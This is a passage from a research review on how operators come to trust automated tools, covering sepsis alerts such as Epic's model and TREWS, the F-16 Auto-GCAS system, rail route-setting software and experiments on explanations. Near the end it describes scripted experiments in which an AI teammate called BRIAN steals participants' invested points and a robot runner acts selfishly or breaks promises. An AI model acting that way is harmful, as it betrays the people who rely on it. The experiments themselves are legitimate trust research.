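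The complaint about redundancy had a basis in how the first Epic model worked. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87 per cent of cases overall, in 63 per cent using only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and in 53 per cent using only data from before a blood culture was ordered. Much of its apparent accuracy came from signs in the record that clinicians were already suspicious, so the alert often told them what they had just worked out themselves. CONCERN also uses nurses' suspicion, but it does so deliberately and passes it on to colleagues who may not share it yet. The commentary contrasts the Epic model with TREWS, a sepsis system that Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive care doctors, and whose use was associated with fewer deaths in a trial at several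 hospitals.

The second version is better in this respect. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They used a standard measure, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, which would be 0.5 for a model that guessed. The figure was between 0.82 and 0.92 for the new version, depending on the health system, and between 0.65 and 0.84 for the original. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the new version's figure was still between 0.80 and 0.90. When it correctly predicted sepsis, it typically did so between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting it.

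The new version of Epic's sepsis tool can give clinicians useful information, but they may still be slow to trust it. At a threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original.

Staff may ignore alerts because they are overloaded rather than because they distrust the tool. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and the October 2026 commentary attributes this to workload and alert fatigue as much as to the model's failures. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*,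 which describes the episode, notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time. A nurse with three very sick patients may believe an alert about a fourth and still be unable to act on it.

### Auto-GCAS and the F-16 pilots

Few researchers have tracked trust in a single system for more than a few months. The best field record is of US Air Force pilots' trust in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which stops a fighter from flying into the ground when its pilot is disoriented or has passed out from the force of a turn.

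Earlier ground-collision systems only warned the pilot. They gave so many unnecessary warnings that pilots turned them off, and they couldn't help a pilot who was unconscious. A 2005–06 review for the US Defense Department found that these crashes had not become less frequent despite numerous warning systems, according to *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014). Auto-GCAS compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and hands the aircraft back to the pilot.

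The engineers ranked preventing collisions third among their aims, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. To find out what would count as getting in the way, they had test pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable continuing. The pilots then rated their anxiety so that the engineers could tell whether anyone had pulled up earlier or later than intended. From these flights, the engineers concluded that pilots would accept an automatic recovery that began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still succeed.

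Test pilots interviewed for *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues) said that Auto-GCAS did not act sooner than they would have. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) found that, for the 15 test pilots in the same research programme, avoiding false alarms did more than anything else to create trust. The pilots also valued the recovery manoeuvre, which they had learned in training, and a pair of arrowheads on the display that moved towards each other as the system came closer to acting.

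Auto-GCAS avoids the problem that clinicians have with disagreement because it activates only after an alert pilot would have pulled up, so it almost never conflicts with the judgment of a pilot who knows what is happening. A sepsis warning is useful because it arrives before the clinician would have acted, so it will sometimes conflict with the judgment of competent clinicians.

Auto-GCAS acts by itself instead of advising the pilot, so it is not a decision-support tool, which limits what its history can show about such tools. An F-16 pilot mainly decides whether to leave the system on, not whether to accept each recovery. A false alarm is also more serious when the machine takes the controls than when a message appears on a screen. Most importantly, pilots learn within seconds whether a recovery was needed, because they can see whether the ground was close and know whether they had been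 about to pull up. A doctor who dismisses an alert may wait days to find out whether it was right, and the answer may still be unclear.

*Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises three annual rounds of surveys and interviews with F-16 pilots between 2015 and 2018.

| Year | Pilots surveyed | Interviews | Trust | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
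| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high among all | About 34% |

Lyons does not define the activation rate, but it appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced the system taking over.

In the first year, early errors made pilots uncertain, many knew little about the system, and some units flew with the system off. An early rescue nevertheless raised trust considerably. In the second year, the system's performance was the main influence on trust, and Lyons identifies the rescue of a student pilot, which the aircraft recorded on video, as a turning point. Pilots were also increasingly worried about a new kind of nuisance activation, in which the system took over when they didn't need it to. By the third year, a second video was circulating that showed the rescue of a student and an instructor. A fix for the nuisance activations was on its way, and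 instructors had made the system part of the training course. Pilots had also been practising with a related function that let them start the recovery themselves, so they knew how the manoeuvre felt before they needed it.

These changes happened together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The research team was also passing its results to the engineers, who used them to improve the system, so the pilots in the third year were judging a better product. Fewer pilots took part each year, and Lyons does not say whether they were the same people. If doubters were more likely to drop out, trust would have seemed to rise even if nobody had changed their mind. Still, the change from units flying with the system off to almost universal trust is too large to attribute to dropouts alone.

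If the activation rate means what it appears to, about two-thirds of the pilots in the third year trusted Auto-GCAS highly even though it had never taken over while they were flying. They had practised the manoeuvre and seen the videos. A recording of a rescue is good evidence that the system can work, and better evidence than most operators of advisory tools get, since an alert that saves a patient leaves no comparable record. It is much weaker evidence of how often the system works, because people do not circulate videos of uneventful flights. Lyons and colleagues had warned in 2015 that pilots who trusted the system too much might fly more aggressively, believing it would always save them. Trust was high in all three rounds, but that does not show whether it was calibrated.

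### How trust falls and recovers after errors

The early errors did not permanently damage pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS. Lyons attributes this to "attribution & technical information", meaning that pilots could find out what had gone wrong and why. The later nuisance activations fit the same explanation, since by the third year pilots understood them, could predict them and had some control over the system's behaviour. Trust kept rising even before the correction arrived.

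Clinicians tolerated CONCERN's errors for similar reasons. One doctor recalled a patient whom CONCERN had marked yellow only because staff were writing a lot of notes about other matters. The doctor knew why the score was wrong but was still glad of the prompt to check. A nurse sometimes wondered why a patient who had needed attention all day was not marked red. This happened too rarely for the nurse to dismiss the tool, and the nurse kept checking the scores at the start of each shift.

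An explanation probably helps because the operator then knows where else to expect the error. The doctor could trust a yellow circle a little less for patients with a lot of paperwork and just as much for everyone else. Lee and See call this specificity. Without an explanation, the operator can allow for the error only by trusting the tool less in every case. Users of the first Epic system were often in that position. The alert didn't make clear what had triggered it, and users couldn't reopen it once they had closed it, so a nurse who wanted to discuss it with a doctor had nothing to show them.

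Low trust at the beginning can also be healthy. The engineers who developed Auto-GCAS told Niedober and colleagues that they had a professional duty not to trust a new system until it had proved itself, and that their distrust faded as the test results came in. Operators who expect perfection at the start have more trust to lose. In the first year of the F-16 study, pilots' trust was related to how strongly they believed that automation either works perfectly or is broken.

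The evidence conflicts on whether a hospital should try to win back its staff's trust just by reducing the number of alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing the Epic model for a period after each alert. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence and found that the model's ability to rank patients hour by hour fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suggest that patients who develop sepsis often set off an early alert that counts as false, and the silence then hides a later one that would have been true. Staff might well like the tool better with fewer alerts, even though it would be less trustworthy.

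### Whether distrust spreads to other machines

Operators increasingly supervise several machines at once. A 2009 experiment by Keller and Rice found that when one automated aid made mistakes, people also lost trust in others that were working properly. Mator and Piper, in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, describe two theories of how people trust such systems. One is that people form a single level of trust for the whole system. The other is that they judge each component on its own record, as calibrated trust would require.

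Lyons, Mator and three colleagues did not find this effect when they tested fighter pilots, although researchers often cite it as a danger for pilots who will fly alongside groups of drones. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reports that 13 experienced pilots flew six missions, each with four drones, in a realistic cockpit simulator. In four of the missions, one drone lagged behind the formation before correcting itself. At the end of each mission, the pilot chose one drone to attack a ground target. The faulty drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the other three, although dealing with it took more mental effort. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities made no clear difference either.

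With 13 pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, and Lyons told Dolan that others needed to repeat it. The error was also mild. Dolan's account credits the pilots' expertise for their ability to distinguish between the drones, and the earlier experiments had relied on students. But the pilots also always knew which drone had made the error, because a controller told them over the headset if they had not reported it within 20 seconds. Separating the two explanations would require running the same missions with students who get the controller's message and with pilots who don't.

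## How much of the tool operators need to understand

F-16 pilots kept trusting Auto-GCAS despite its nuisance activations, partly because they knew what caused them. Many operators know far less about their tools, and the findings of two field studies seem to conflict on whether that matters. British rail signallers who said they understood their automatic route-setting system intervened less than colleagues who said they didn't. But doctors and nurses at a US hospital trusted a sepsis alert without knowing how it worked, and some misunderstood it.

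### Rail signallers and automatic route setting

Signallers control which route each train takes through their area and which goes first when two need the same track. In parts of Britain, software called Automated Route Setting (ARS) makes most of these decisions from the timetable, with rules for prioritising late trains. It doesn't show which route it will set next. Signallers who expect a poor decision can set another route before the software acts, or stop it from acting on one section of track. They often intervene in these ways, but they rarely switch it off. ARS acts unless somebody prevents it, so it isn't strictly a decision-support tool, but it is a better guide to such tools than Auto-GCAS because signallers decide many times in a shift whether to rely on it.

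Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, compared what signallers did with what they thought of the software. They observed 21 signallers at eight workstations in four signalling centres. All were men, and each had used ARS for at least five years. An observation lasted 90 minutes, always starting at 4.30 pm. Three of the men happened to be on duty for two observations, making 24 in all. Every five seconds, the observer recorded what the signaller was doing, using five codes:

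- monitoring, which meant watching the screens and doing nothing else
- intervening, mostly by setting a route by hand
- planning, such as looking up timetables and delays
- communicating, by telephone or with colleagues nearby
- quiet time, which covered anything unrelated to signalling, such as reading a newspaper or making tea.

At one centre, a sixth code covered the cameras that signallers use to check level crossings. In a test of the method, two observers agreed 80 per cent of the time.

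On average, signallers spent 48 per cent of their time monitoring, 9 per cent intervening and 22 per cent in quiet time. Individuals differed widely, with quiet time taking up 4 per cent of one observation and 66 per cent of another.

Afterwards, each signaller rated 19 statements about ARS on a five-point scale, covering trust factors from earlier research, including reliability, competence, predictability, feedback and understanding. The researchers expected signallers with less trust in ARS to monitor and intervene more and to have less quiet time. To allow for differences between workstations, they compared the three observations at each one, where the traffic was nearly identical, and classed each signaller as low, medium or high on each activity. They excluded repeat observations and two with significant disruption, which left 19 signallers. They ran t tests, which compare the gap between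 two groups' averages with the variation inside the groups. With groups this small, a t value above about 2.2 would occur less than one time in 20 if there were no real difference.

The eight signallers who intervened least and the five who intervened most gave clearly different answers to seven statements:

| Statement | Who agreed more | t |
|---|---|---|
| I understand how ARS works | Low intervention | 2.85 |
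| I understand why ARS makes the decisions it does | Low intervention | 2.78 |
| I trust ARS | Low intervention | 2.48 |
| I can rely on ARS to function as it should | Low intervention | 2.43 |
| ARS gives explicit information on its intended actions | Low intervention | 2.39 |
| I feel certain ARS will cope, even without a reason to expect it | Low intervention | 2.37 |
| ARS is very unpredictable | High intervention | 2.34 |

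Signallers with a lot of quiet time were also more likely to find ARS easy to understand, and to believe it was right when they were unsure about one of its decisions. Balfe and colleagues found no differences between signallers who monitored a lot and those who monitored little. Ratings of ARS's competence did not differ between any of the groups. They concluded that understanding distinguished the signallers more than any other factor, whereas in laboratory experiments, reliability and competence had usually mattered most.

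The general pattern is better supported than the ranking. The t values are close together, and the researchers did not test whether understanding had a significantly larger effect than other factors, such as feedback. They also made at least 57 comparisons (19 statements for each of three activities), of which about three would probably have been significant by chance alone. Nine were significant, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but nobody can tell which results are due to chance.

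Competence may still matter to trust, even though it didn't separate the groups. All the signallers agreed that ARS works well when trains are running normally, so their answers couldn't reveal a difference. Laboratory experiments often vary how competent the machine is, but these signallers all had the same software. Its competence could still determine how far they trusted it as a group, while understanding accounted for the differences between them.

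Signallers rated their own understanding of ARS and were not tested on it, so it is also unclear what the ratings measured. Relying on ARS could also lead to understanding it, rather than the reverse, because signallers who leave the software alone see more of its decisions. Observing someone for 90 minutes may not reveal their habits. One signaller, observed twice at the same workstation on days when trains ran smoothly, intervened far more on one day than on the other.

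### Clinicians and the TREWS sepsis alert

TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis system, estimates a patient's risk from their medical history and current measurements. Its developers trained the model on five years of records from three hospitals, so it combines these measurements in ways that no one wrote down as rules. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses who used TREWS at a 285-bed community hospital in the north-eastern United States. Each had used it for at least six months when interviewed, between October 2018 and April 2019.

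In the interviews, clinicians said they thought TREWS was more reliable than the hospital's previous alert, but most couldn't say how it worked differently. Some believed that, like the old alert, it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits. They regarded TREWS as "a second pair of eyes" and kept responsibility for the diagnosis, so they followed their own judgement when they disagreed with the tool. They learned to trust it by seeing how it behaved with different kinds of patient, and from studies and colleagues' recommendations. They still worried that doctors would lose their skills by depending on such tools, and that regulators might use the tools to impose treatment that a doctor thought wrong.

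Some clinicians were curious about the model, but they did not think seeing its logic would change what they did for a particular patient. The TREWS page already listed the measurements in the model and put a star beside the most important. To find these, the developers replaced each of the patient's values with the population average and calculated how much the predicted risk changed. Clinicians had little time to explore such features of the page.

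Clinicians using TREWS, a sepsis alert system, cared much more about seeing the signs of sepsis for themselves than about understanding how the tool worked. Doctors begin treatment when they find particular symptoms, so they have little to act on if an alert arrives before any appear. After hearing this from clinicians, the developers made TREWS hold its alerts until there was some sign that the patient's organs were failing. Henry and colleagues think this delay probably helped clinicians trust the system.

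Later figures suggest that the interviewees' acceptance of TREWS was not unusual. Over two years at five hospitals, the system screened 469,419 visits and produced 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89 per cent of these alerts, and for 53 per cent within an hour. Response rates for most earlier systems were between 6 and 45 per cent. Clinicians kept responding to TREWS even though they confirmed sepsis in only 38 per cent of the alerts they evaluated and rejected or left open the rest.

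Clinicians can evaluate an alert without trusting it, since dismissing an alert also counts as evaluating it. The 38 per cent figure also partly measures agreement, because clinicians confirmed sepsis on the same page where they could dismiss the alert. Agreement is as weak a test of trust here as it was for CONCERN.

The interviews were also limited to clinicians at one hospital who answered an invitation. Their previous alert had been so irritating that almost any replacement would have compared well. The researchers also had an interest in the system's success. Two of them, Henry and Saria, had co-written a 2015 paper on an early version of the risk score, and the study's listed affiliations include a company, Bayesian Health. These limitations don't make the clinicians' misunderstandings of the model less credible, since developers have little reason to advertise them.

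### Knowing, predicting and checking

The studies conflict less if "understanding" a tool can mean three different things: knowing how it turns inputs into advice, being able to predict what it will do in a given situation, or being able to check a particular piece of advice against other evidence before acting on it.

People can have one of these without the others. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a refrigerator. To understand the controls, its owner needs to know what turning a dial will do, but not the physics of cooling. Similarly, a doctor who couldn't describe the TREWS model or guess when it would next raise an alert could still examine the patient.

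ARS gives no warning of its next decision, so signallers have to predict it if they want to prevent a bad route. Those who can't may set the route by hand to be safe, which would explain why signallers with less understanding intervened more. Clinicians don't need to predict what TREWS will do, because its alerts don't affect a patient's care until somebody responds.

The signallers' answers only partly support this account. Just one of the three statements about predictability separated the groups, compared with two of the three about understanding. If prediction were what mattered, the predictability statements should have separated the groups best. The small sample may have hidden some differences, or signallers may use their knowledge of how ARS works to predict what it will do. Experiments can separate these possibilities better, because researchers can give people one kind of understanding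 and withhold the others.

### What knowing the algorithm changes

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment with professional operators. In a computer simulation, 24 US Army aviators had to keep a moving circle on a target, manage fuel, respond to warning lights and answer radio calls. When the software estimated that they had too much to do, it took over one of these tasks or suggested doing so. In half of the sessions, an added panel showed the estimate and the thresholds at which the software would take over a task or give it back. The panel also let the pilots adjust some of the software's decisions.

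A panel that explained the software's rules did not make the pilots feel they understood the system better. Their average rating of their own understanding was 5.1 out of 7 without the panel and 5.0 with it. Their trust did not change significantly either. The trust measure combined ratings with how much the pilots used the automation and how long they spent looking at tasks it was already doing. The experiment had 24 pilots, so it could have missed a small effect.

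The panel may have helped pilots to anticipate events. The researchers paused the task at intervals and asked what was about to happen, and pilots scored an average of 0.63 out of 1 with the panel and 0.29 without it. According to the report's summary, however, pilots anticipated events better without the panel, so either the summary or the published averages must be wrong. The questions covered the task as a whole, such as when the next prompt for a workload rating would appear, as well as the software's behaviour.

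Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the panel that shows the software's rules when conditions are demanding, because they found that it increased workload, but their averages give little support for that finding. Pilots rated their workload about the same with and without the panel, and their pupils, which widen with mental effort, widened less when it was visible. Seeing the rules does not seem to have made these pilots trust the software noticeably more.

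### Feeling able to predict a tool

*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) tested whether people who feel able to predict a system can really do so. Two hundred people recruited online each saw 20 decisions by a program that judged whether a restaurant review was positive or negative. The program was wrong half the time and had quirks that an attentive person could learn, such as treating "don't" differently from "do not". Participants then predicted its decisions on new sentences.

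Some participants saw only the program's decisions. Others also saw how much each word had contributed, either as a heatmap over the sentence or as a bar chart. The two displays contained the same information, but people who saw the heatmap felt that the program was more predictable, even though they did not predict it any better. Making the program partly random made people's predictions much worse but did not change how predictable they felt it was.

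People who found the program predictable tended to trust it, with a correlation of 0.56. But once Schuff and colleagues had controlled for perceived predictability and other differences, the people who trusted the program more were worse at predicting it. The researchers suggest that participants relied on their own reading of each sentence and mistook this for knowledge of the program.

This is a good reason to be cautious about the signallers' ratings. A signaller who reports understanding ARS may just be comfortable with it, which could explain why he intervenes less. But he has also watched the software's decisions and their results for at least five years, while Schuff's participants had 20 examples. Researchers could test this by pausing a rail simulator just before ARS sets a route and asking signallers which route it will choose. If those who rated their understanding highly also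 predicted better, their ratings would be more credible. Signallers would have much less to predict if a display showed them the next few routes. The preview that one interviewee wanted for MACHINA would do the same for telescope schedules.

Predictability may also affect reliance less than designers expect. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) compared how much people used an AI tool when it made mistakes on easy tasks and when it made them on hard ones. The researchers expected mistakes on easy tasks to put people off more, because they assumed that a tool that fails at simple things and succeeds at difficult ones is hard to predict. People used the tool less after seeing more errors, but whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference. The experiment tests the effect of predictability only indirectly, because the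 researchers' assumption may not hold. Someone who notices that a tool always fails on easy tasks can predict when it will fail.

### Whether people check when they can

In most recent experiments, giving people a way to check advice did not help them reject wrong advice, or at least not by itself. This is unexpected if clinicians trusted TREWS because they could check its alerts.

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) asked students to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. Software recommended one of them and was right 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, it had left out something on the map that affected a vehicle, such as rain, or miscalculated its effect. A fuller display made these errors visible. If the software had left out the rain, for example, anyone who compared the map with a bar chart of the vehicle's scores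 could see that the rain symbol was missing from the chart.

The two new experiments gave mixed results, so the researchers pooled them with their four earlier studies of the same task. With the fuller display, people trusted the software more, decided faster and accepted more of its correct advice, but they were no better at rejecting its wrong advice. When participants could choose between displays, they chose the fuller one for only 41 per cent of missions. They chose it more often for missions that seemed difficult, but not for those where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 participants never chose it at all.

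Two other experiments had similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. They did not significantly change how often people overrode wrong advice, which was 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0 per cent of questions correctly alone and 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer. When an explanation was added, they answered 48.8 per cent correctly but were more confident.

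An explanation that only makes people agree with a tool more often can still improve their results, provided the tool is usually right. Suppose a tool is right in 80 cases out of 100 and people respond to it as they did in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Without explanations, they would follow about 56 of the 80 correct recommendations and override eight of the 20 wrong ones, making 64 good decisions. With explanations, they would make about 67, although they would be no better at telling right advice from wrong. The gain would disappear if the tool were right in only a third of cases, and many sepsis alerts are right less often than that.

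This may explain why reviews of this research sound more optimistic than the individual experiments. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* describes Sargent and colleagues' meta-analysis of 89 experiments, in which transparency improved accuracy, speed and trust but may also have led people to rely on a tool when it was wrong. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, the experiments covered several kinds of transparency, including displaying the raw data behind the advice, stating how confident the tool was and teaching people about its algorithm. The average result across all of them therefore doesn't show much about which kinds helped.

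People may fail to check a tool's advice partly because reading its explanation feels like checking. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports a test of a prototype that recommended changes to hospital shift plans. Participants liked its explanations, and four said explanations made them more willing to trust or act on the advice. But the explanations did not change how much advice they accepted or how confident they were in their decisions. Eye tracking showed that participants spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the shift plan, which they needed to look at to judge the advice.

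In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off when they made the evidence easier to reach. They asked 208 people recruited online to decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict on the same page. They said these documents were their most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong. When the system also gave a written explanation, they used the documents less, but went back to them if the explanation seemed weak. Participants tended to use the explanations if they trusted the system more and the evidence if they trusted it less.

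Together, these experiments suggest that being able to check a tool's output helps only when checking is easy and the operator has a reason to do it. Hospital staff meet both conditions, because they will probably see the patient anyway and are responsible if something goes wrong. The experiments mostly used students or people recruited online, who risked a small bonus at most, so professionals may check more carefully than these results suggest. The results are still a reason not to assume that a tool is safe because its errors are visible to anyone who looks.

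### Explanations that clinicians and controllers can use

Studies of doctors show that the form of an explanation matters. In *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and Saria, 2024), doctors read chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI assistant. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global* reports that 220 doctors took part and read eight cases each. Some saw local explanations, which highlighted the part of the image that led to the advice. Others saw global explanations, which presented similar images from earlier cases. Doctors placed more of what the paper calls "simple trust" in the local explanations, whether or not the advice was correct. A highlighted area shows a doctor where to look, but it also makes wrong advice more convincing. Saria also co-wrote the TREWS study, whose interviewees said they had little need for explanations.

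In a later experiment, one format did help. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,020 assessments by radiologists who worked alone or with one of three kinds of advice from a language model. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 per cent more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 per cent more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. A list comparing several possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, worked less well than the reasoning. The list also made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions, according to the trade-press summary *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*.

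Step-by-step reasoning breaks a diagnosis into smaller statements, some of which a radiologist can compare with the image, but it does not show how the model calculates its answer. Being able to check some of the statements may be why the reasoning helped. The experiment did not test this, however, and the radiologists may simply have found the longer answer more persuasive. The wider evidence from medical imaging is also mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, reports that explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments and improved their diagnoses or decisions in 23 of 34 studies.

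Clinicians who ask for explanations often want something they can check. *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* examined clinicians' views of a tool that identifies high-risk patients in HIV care. The clinicians said they needed to know why the tool had flagged a patient before they could decide what to do. They were asking for reasons that applied to one patient, not for an account of the model, so their view need not contradict what the TREWS users said. Not all of the HIV clinicians wanted explanations, and they did not want them in every case.

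Experience also affects how much explanation people want. In the 2026 study *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, heatmap explanations had more effect on less experienced users, and some experienced controllers preferred a system that gave no explanation. The researchers suggest that these controllers didn't want to disrupt their established routines. The controllers may also have been able to judge the advice without an explanation.

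*From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of human-AI teams, concludes that people respond best to explanations that appear when they are particularly needed, such as when the tool has low confidence or the action is risky. The students in Tatasciore's study did not ask for more information when more was at stake, which suggests that designers shouldn't leave the timing entirely to operators.

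### When the operator cannot check

Making a tool's advice checkable can also make it less useful. TREWS sent alerts only after signs appeared that a clinician could verify, which lost some of the time that an earlier warning might have gained. Warnings that arrive before anyone can see a problem could help most, but they are also the hardest to check.

Henry and colleagues asked clinicians what would persuade them to act on an alert before a patient had symptoms. Some wanted evidence from a clinical trial. Others said they would have to dismiss an alert and later find out that the patient did have sepsis. Neither would require them to know more about the algorithm, but learning from a dismissed alert would harm a patient. Trial evidence is safer, but it can only show that a tool helps on average. A clinician who relies on it to act on an early alert cannot confirm the alert in that patient,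 and has to trust the people who built and tested the tool.

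## Perceived benevolence in tools and the people behind them

A clinician who acts on a warning that nobody can yet confirm needs the tool's makers to be competent, and also needs them to have had the interests of patients and staff in mind. The 1995 model of trust between people calls this good will benevolence. Researchers who apply the term to software have used it for at least three different beliefs:

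- The tool itself seems to have the operator's interests in mind.
- The tool supports the mission that the operator shares with other people.
- The people who designed, bought or imposed the tool mean well.

Whether a tool helps the people it is meant to serve and whether the managers behind it mean well toward its operators are separate questions. Suppose a hospital installs a sepsis alert that greets nurses by name and thanks them for their work. The alert saves patients, but managers use its log of response times to decide which nurses to dismiss. A nurse would be right to think that the alert serves patients and to distrust the managers, but the alert's friendly manner would be poor evidence about either.

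### Good will as support for the mission

Fitzgerald and colleagues list benevolence among the trust factors for MACHINA, using the term to mean support for the mission, or "mission-based competence". Their main example is a feature that would help telescope sites coordinate, because operators currently know little about other sites' priorities and schedules. The feature would serve the Space Force as a whole, and the researchers expect operators to trust a tool that has it.

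An operator could want that feature without believing that MACHINA cares about anyone. None of the seven interview remarks that the researchers quote beside their requirements is about the good will of the software or its developers. The study is evidence that operators want a tool that is useful beyond their own site, but not that they see benevolence in software as they might in a colleague.

A tool can also support the mission at an operator's expense. If MACHINA gave an hour on a telescope in Hawaii to a more urgent request from Colorado, the Space Force might gain while the operator in Hawaii lost an observation. According to the National Academies, most research on trust in AI and automation assumes a shared goal, but goals may diverge in fast-changing, adversarial conditions.

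Researchers studying online shopping look for benevolence in people rather than tools. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) describes a model by McKnight and colleagues, who built on the 1995 model but asked customers about the competence, benevolence and integrity of the vendor, not the website. Lee and See's idea of a machine's purpose likewise refers to the people who designed it.

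### A machine that steals

A machine that appears to act in bad faith may lose more trust than one that makes a mistake, even if both do the same damage. *The Effect of Perceived Benevolence on Trust in Automation* (Clark, 2018) describes an experiment at the US Naval Postgraduate School that tested this. The 106 participants worked with an AI teammate called BRIAN. They earned points by searching for things on a screen, then chose how many points to invest with BRIAN, which decided how to share the profits. BRIAN lost everything some participants had invested by making an error, and stole everything others had invested.

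In Clark's thesis, *Integrity-Based Trust Violations Within Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), participants reported less trust in BRIAN after the theft than after the error. The amount they invested followed their reported trust more closely than their reliance on BRIAN did, so Clark suggests investment may be the better measure of trust. The difference between participants' behaviour after the theft and after the error was also larger among those who invested more.

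Despite the talk's title, the experiment does not isolate benevolence. Theft harms the victim and breaks a rule, so it counts against both benevolence and integrity, and Clark calls it an integrity violation in the thesis. Participants who regarded BRIAN as pure machinery would also have had good reason to trust it less after a theft, because a program that keeps investors' points has presumably been set up to do so and will probably do it again, whereas a mistake might not recur.

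### Separating ill will from incompetence

Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, tried to separate the three grounds for trust. Each of their 44 participants played a banker who lent real money to a "runner". The runner collected boxes in a virtual maze to earn more money and then decided how much to give back. The runner behaved well at first, but in the third and fourth of five rounds it let the banker down in one of three ways:

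- To suggest a lack of ability, it ran into buildings and searched where there were no boxes.
- To suggest a lack of benevolence, it collected mostly red boxes, which earned money only for the runner, and not the blue and white ones, whose earnings both players could share.
- To suggest a lack of integrity, it collected as many boxes as usual but returned less money than it had promised.

The banker received the same amount in each case. Some participants believed the runner was a person in another room, while others played with Nao, a small humanoid robot on a desk near them. In fact, the researchers had recorded all the runner's moves in advance.

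After each round, participants rated the runner's ability, benevolence and integrity. The table shows how much each part of the experiment affected these ratings and the amount lent. The figures are partial eta squared, the share of the variation in an outcome that one factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors.

| Outcome | Change over the rounds | Type of violation | Human or robot runner |
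|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of ability | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Rating of benevolence | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Rating of integrity | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Money lent | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

All four changes over the rounds were statistically significant. The only other significant effect in the table was that of violation type on ability ratings. Benevolence ratings did not clearly differ between participants who watched the runner selfishly collect red boxes and those who watched it run into buildings, although the selfish behavior should have led to lower ratings. All three ratings fell after every type of violation.

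The experiment therefore can't show that benevolence is unimportant, because the researchers failed to lower it separately from the other ratings. Each combination of violation and partner had only about seven participants, and Alarcon and colleagues say the sample was too small for firm conclusions. They add that the selfish robot may have confused participants, since a robot has no use for money.

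Two results are tentative evidence that people judge a robot's motives differently from a person's. After the violations, participants lent more to the robot than to the supposed human (partial eta squared 0.12). When the runner broke its promise, they also rated the human's integrity lower than the robot's, though the overall pattern behind this comparison narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers suggest that participants may not have thought a robot could betray them.

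*Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021) reports conflicting results from the wider project, which ran several experiments for the US Air Force with 953 participants online and 204 in person. In one in-person experiment, trustworthiness ratings fell further for the robot than for the human after bad or selfish play, but not after a broken promise. In an online experiment with the same violations, the human's overall ratings fell further than the robot's. Alarcon concludes that people are biased against robots, but the results are too inconsistent to support this.

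The online experiment also suggests that people's ratings of a robot's benevolence partly reflect its performance. After a violation, the robot seemed less benevolent to participants who believed that automation either works perfectly or is broken. That belief concerns how well machines work rather than their intentions. Disappointed participants may have given the robot lower ratings on every question.

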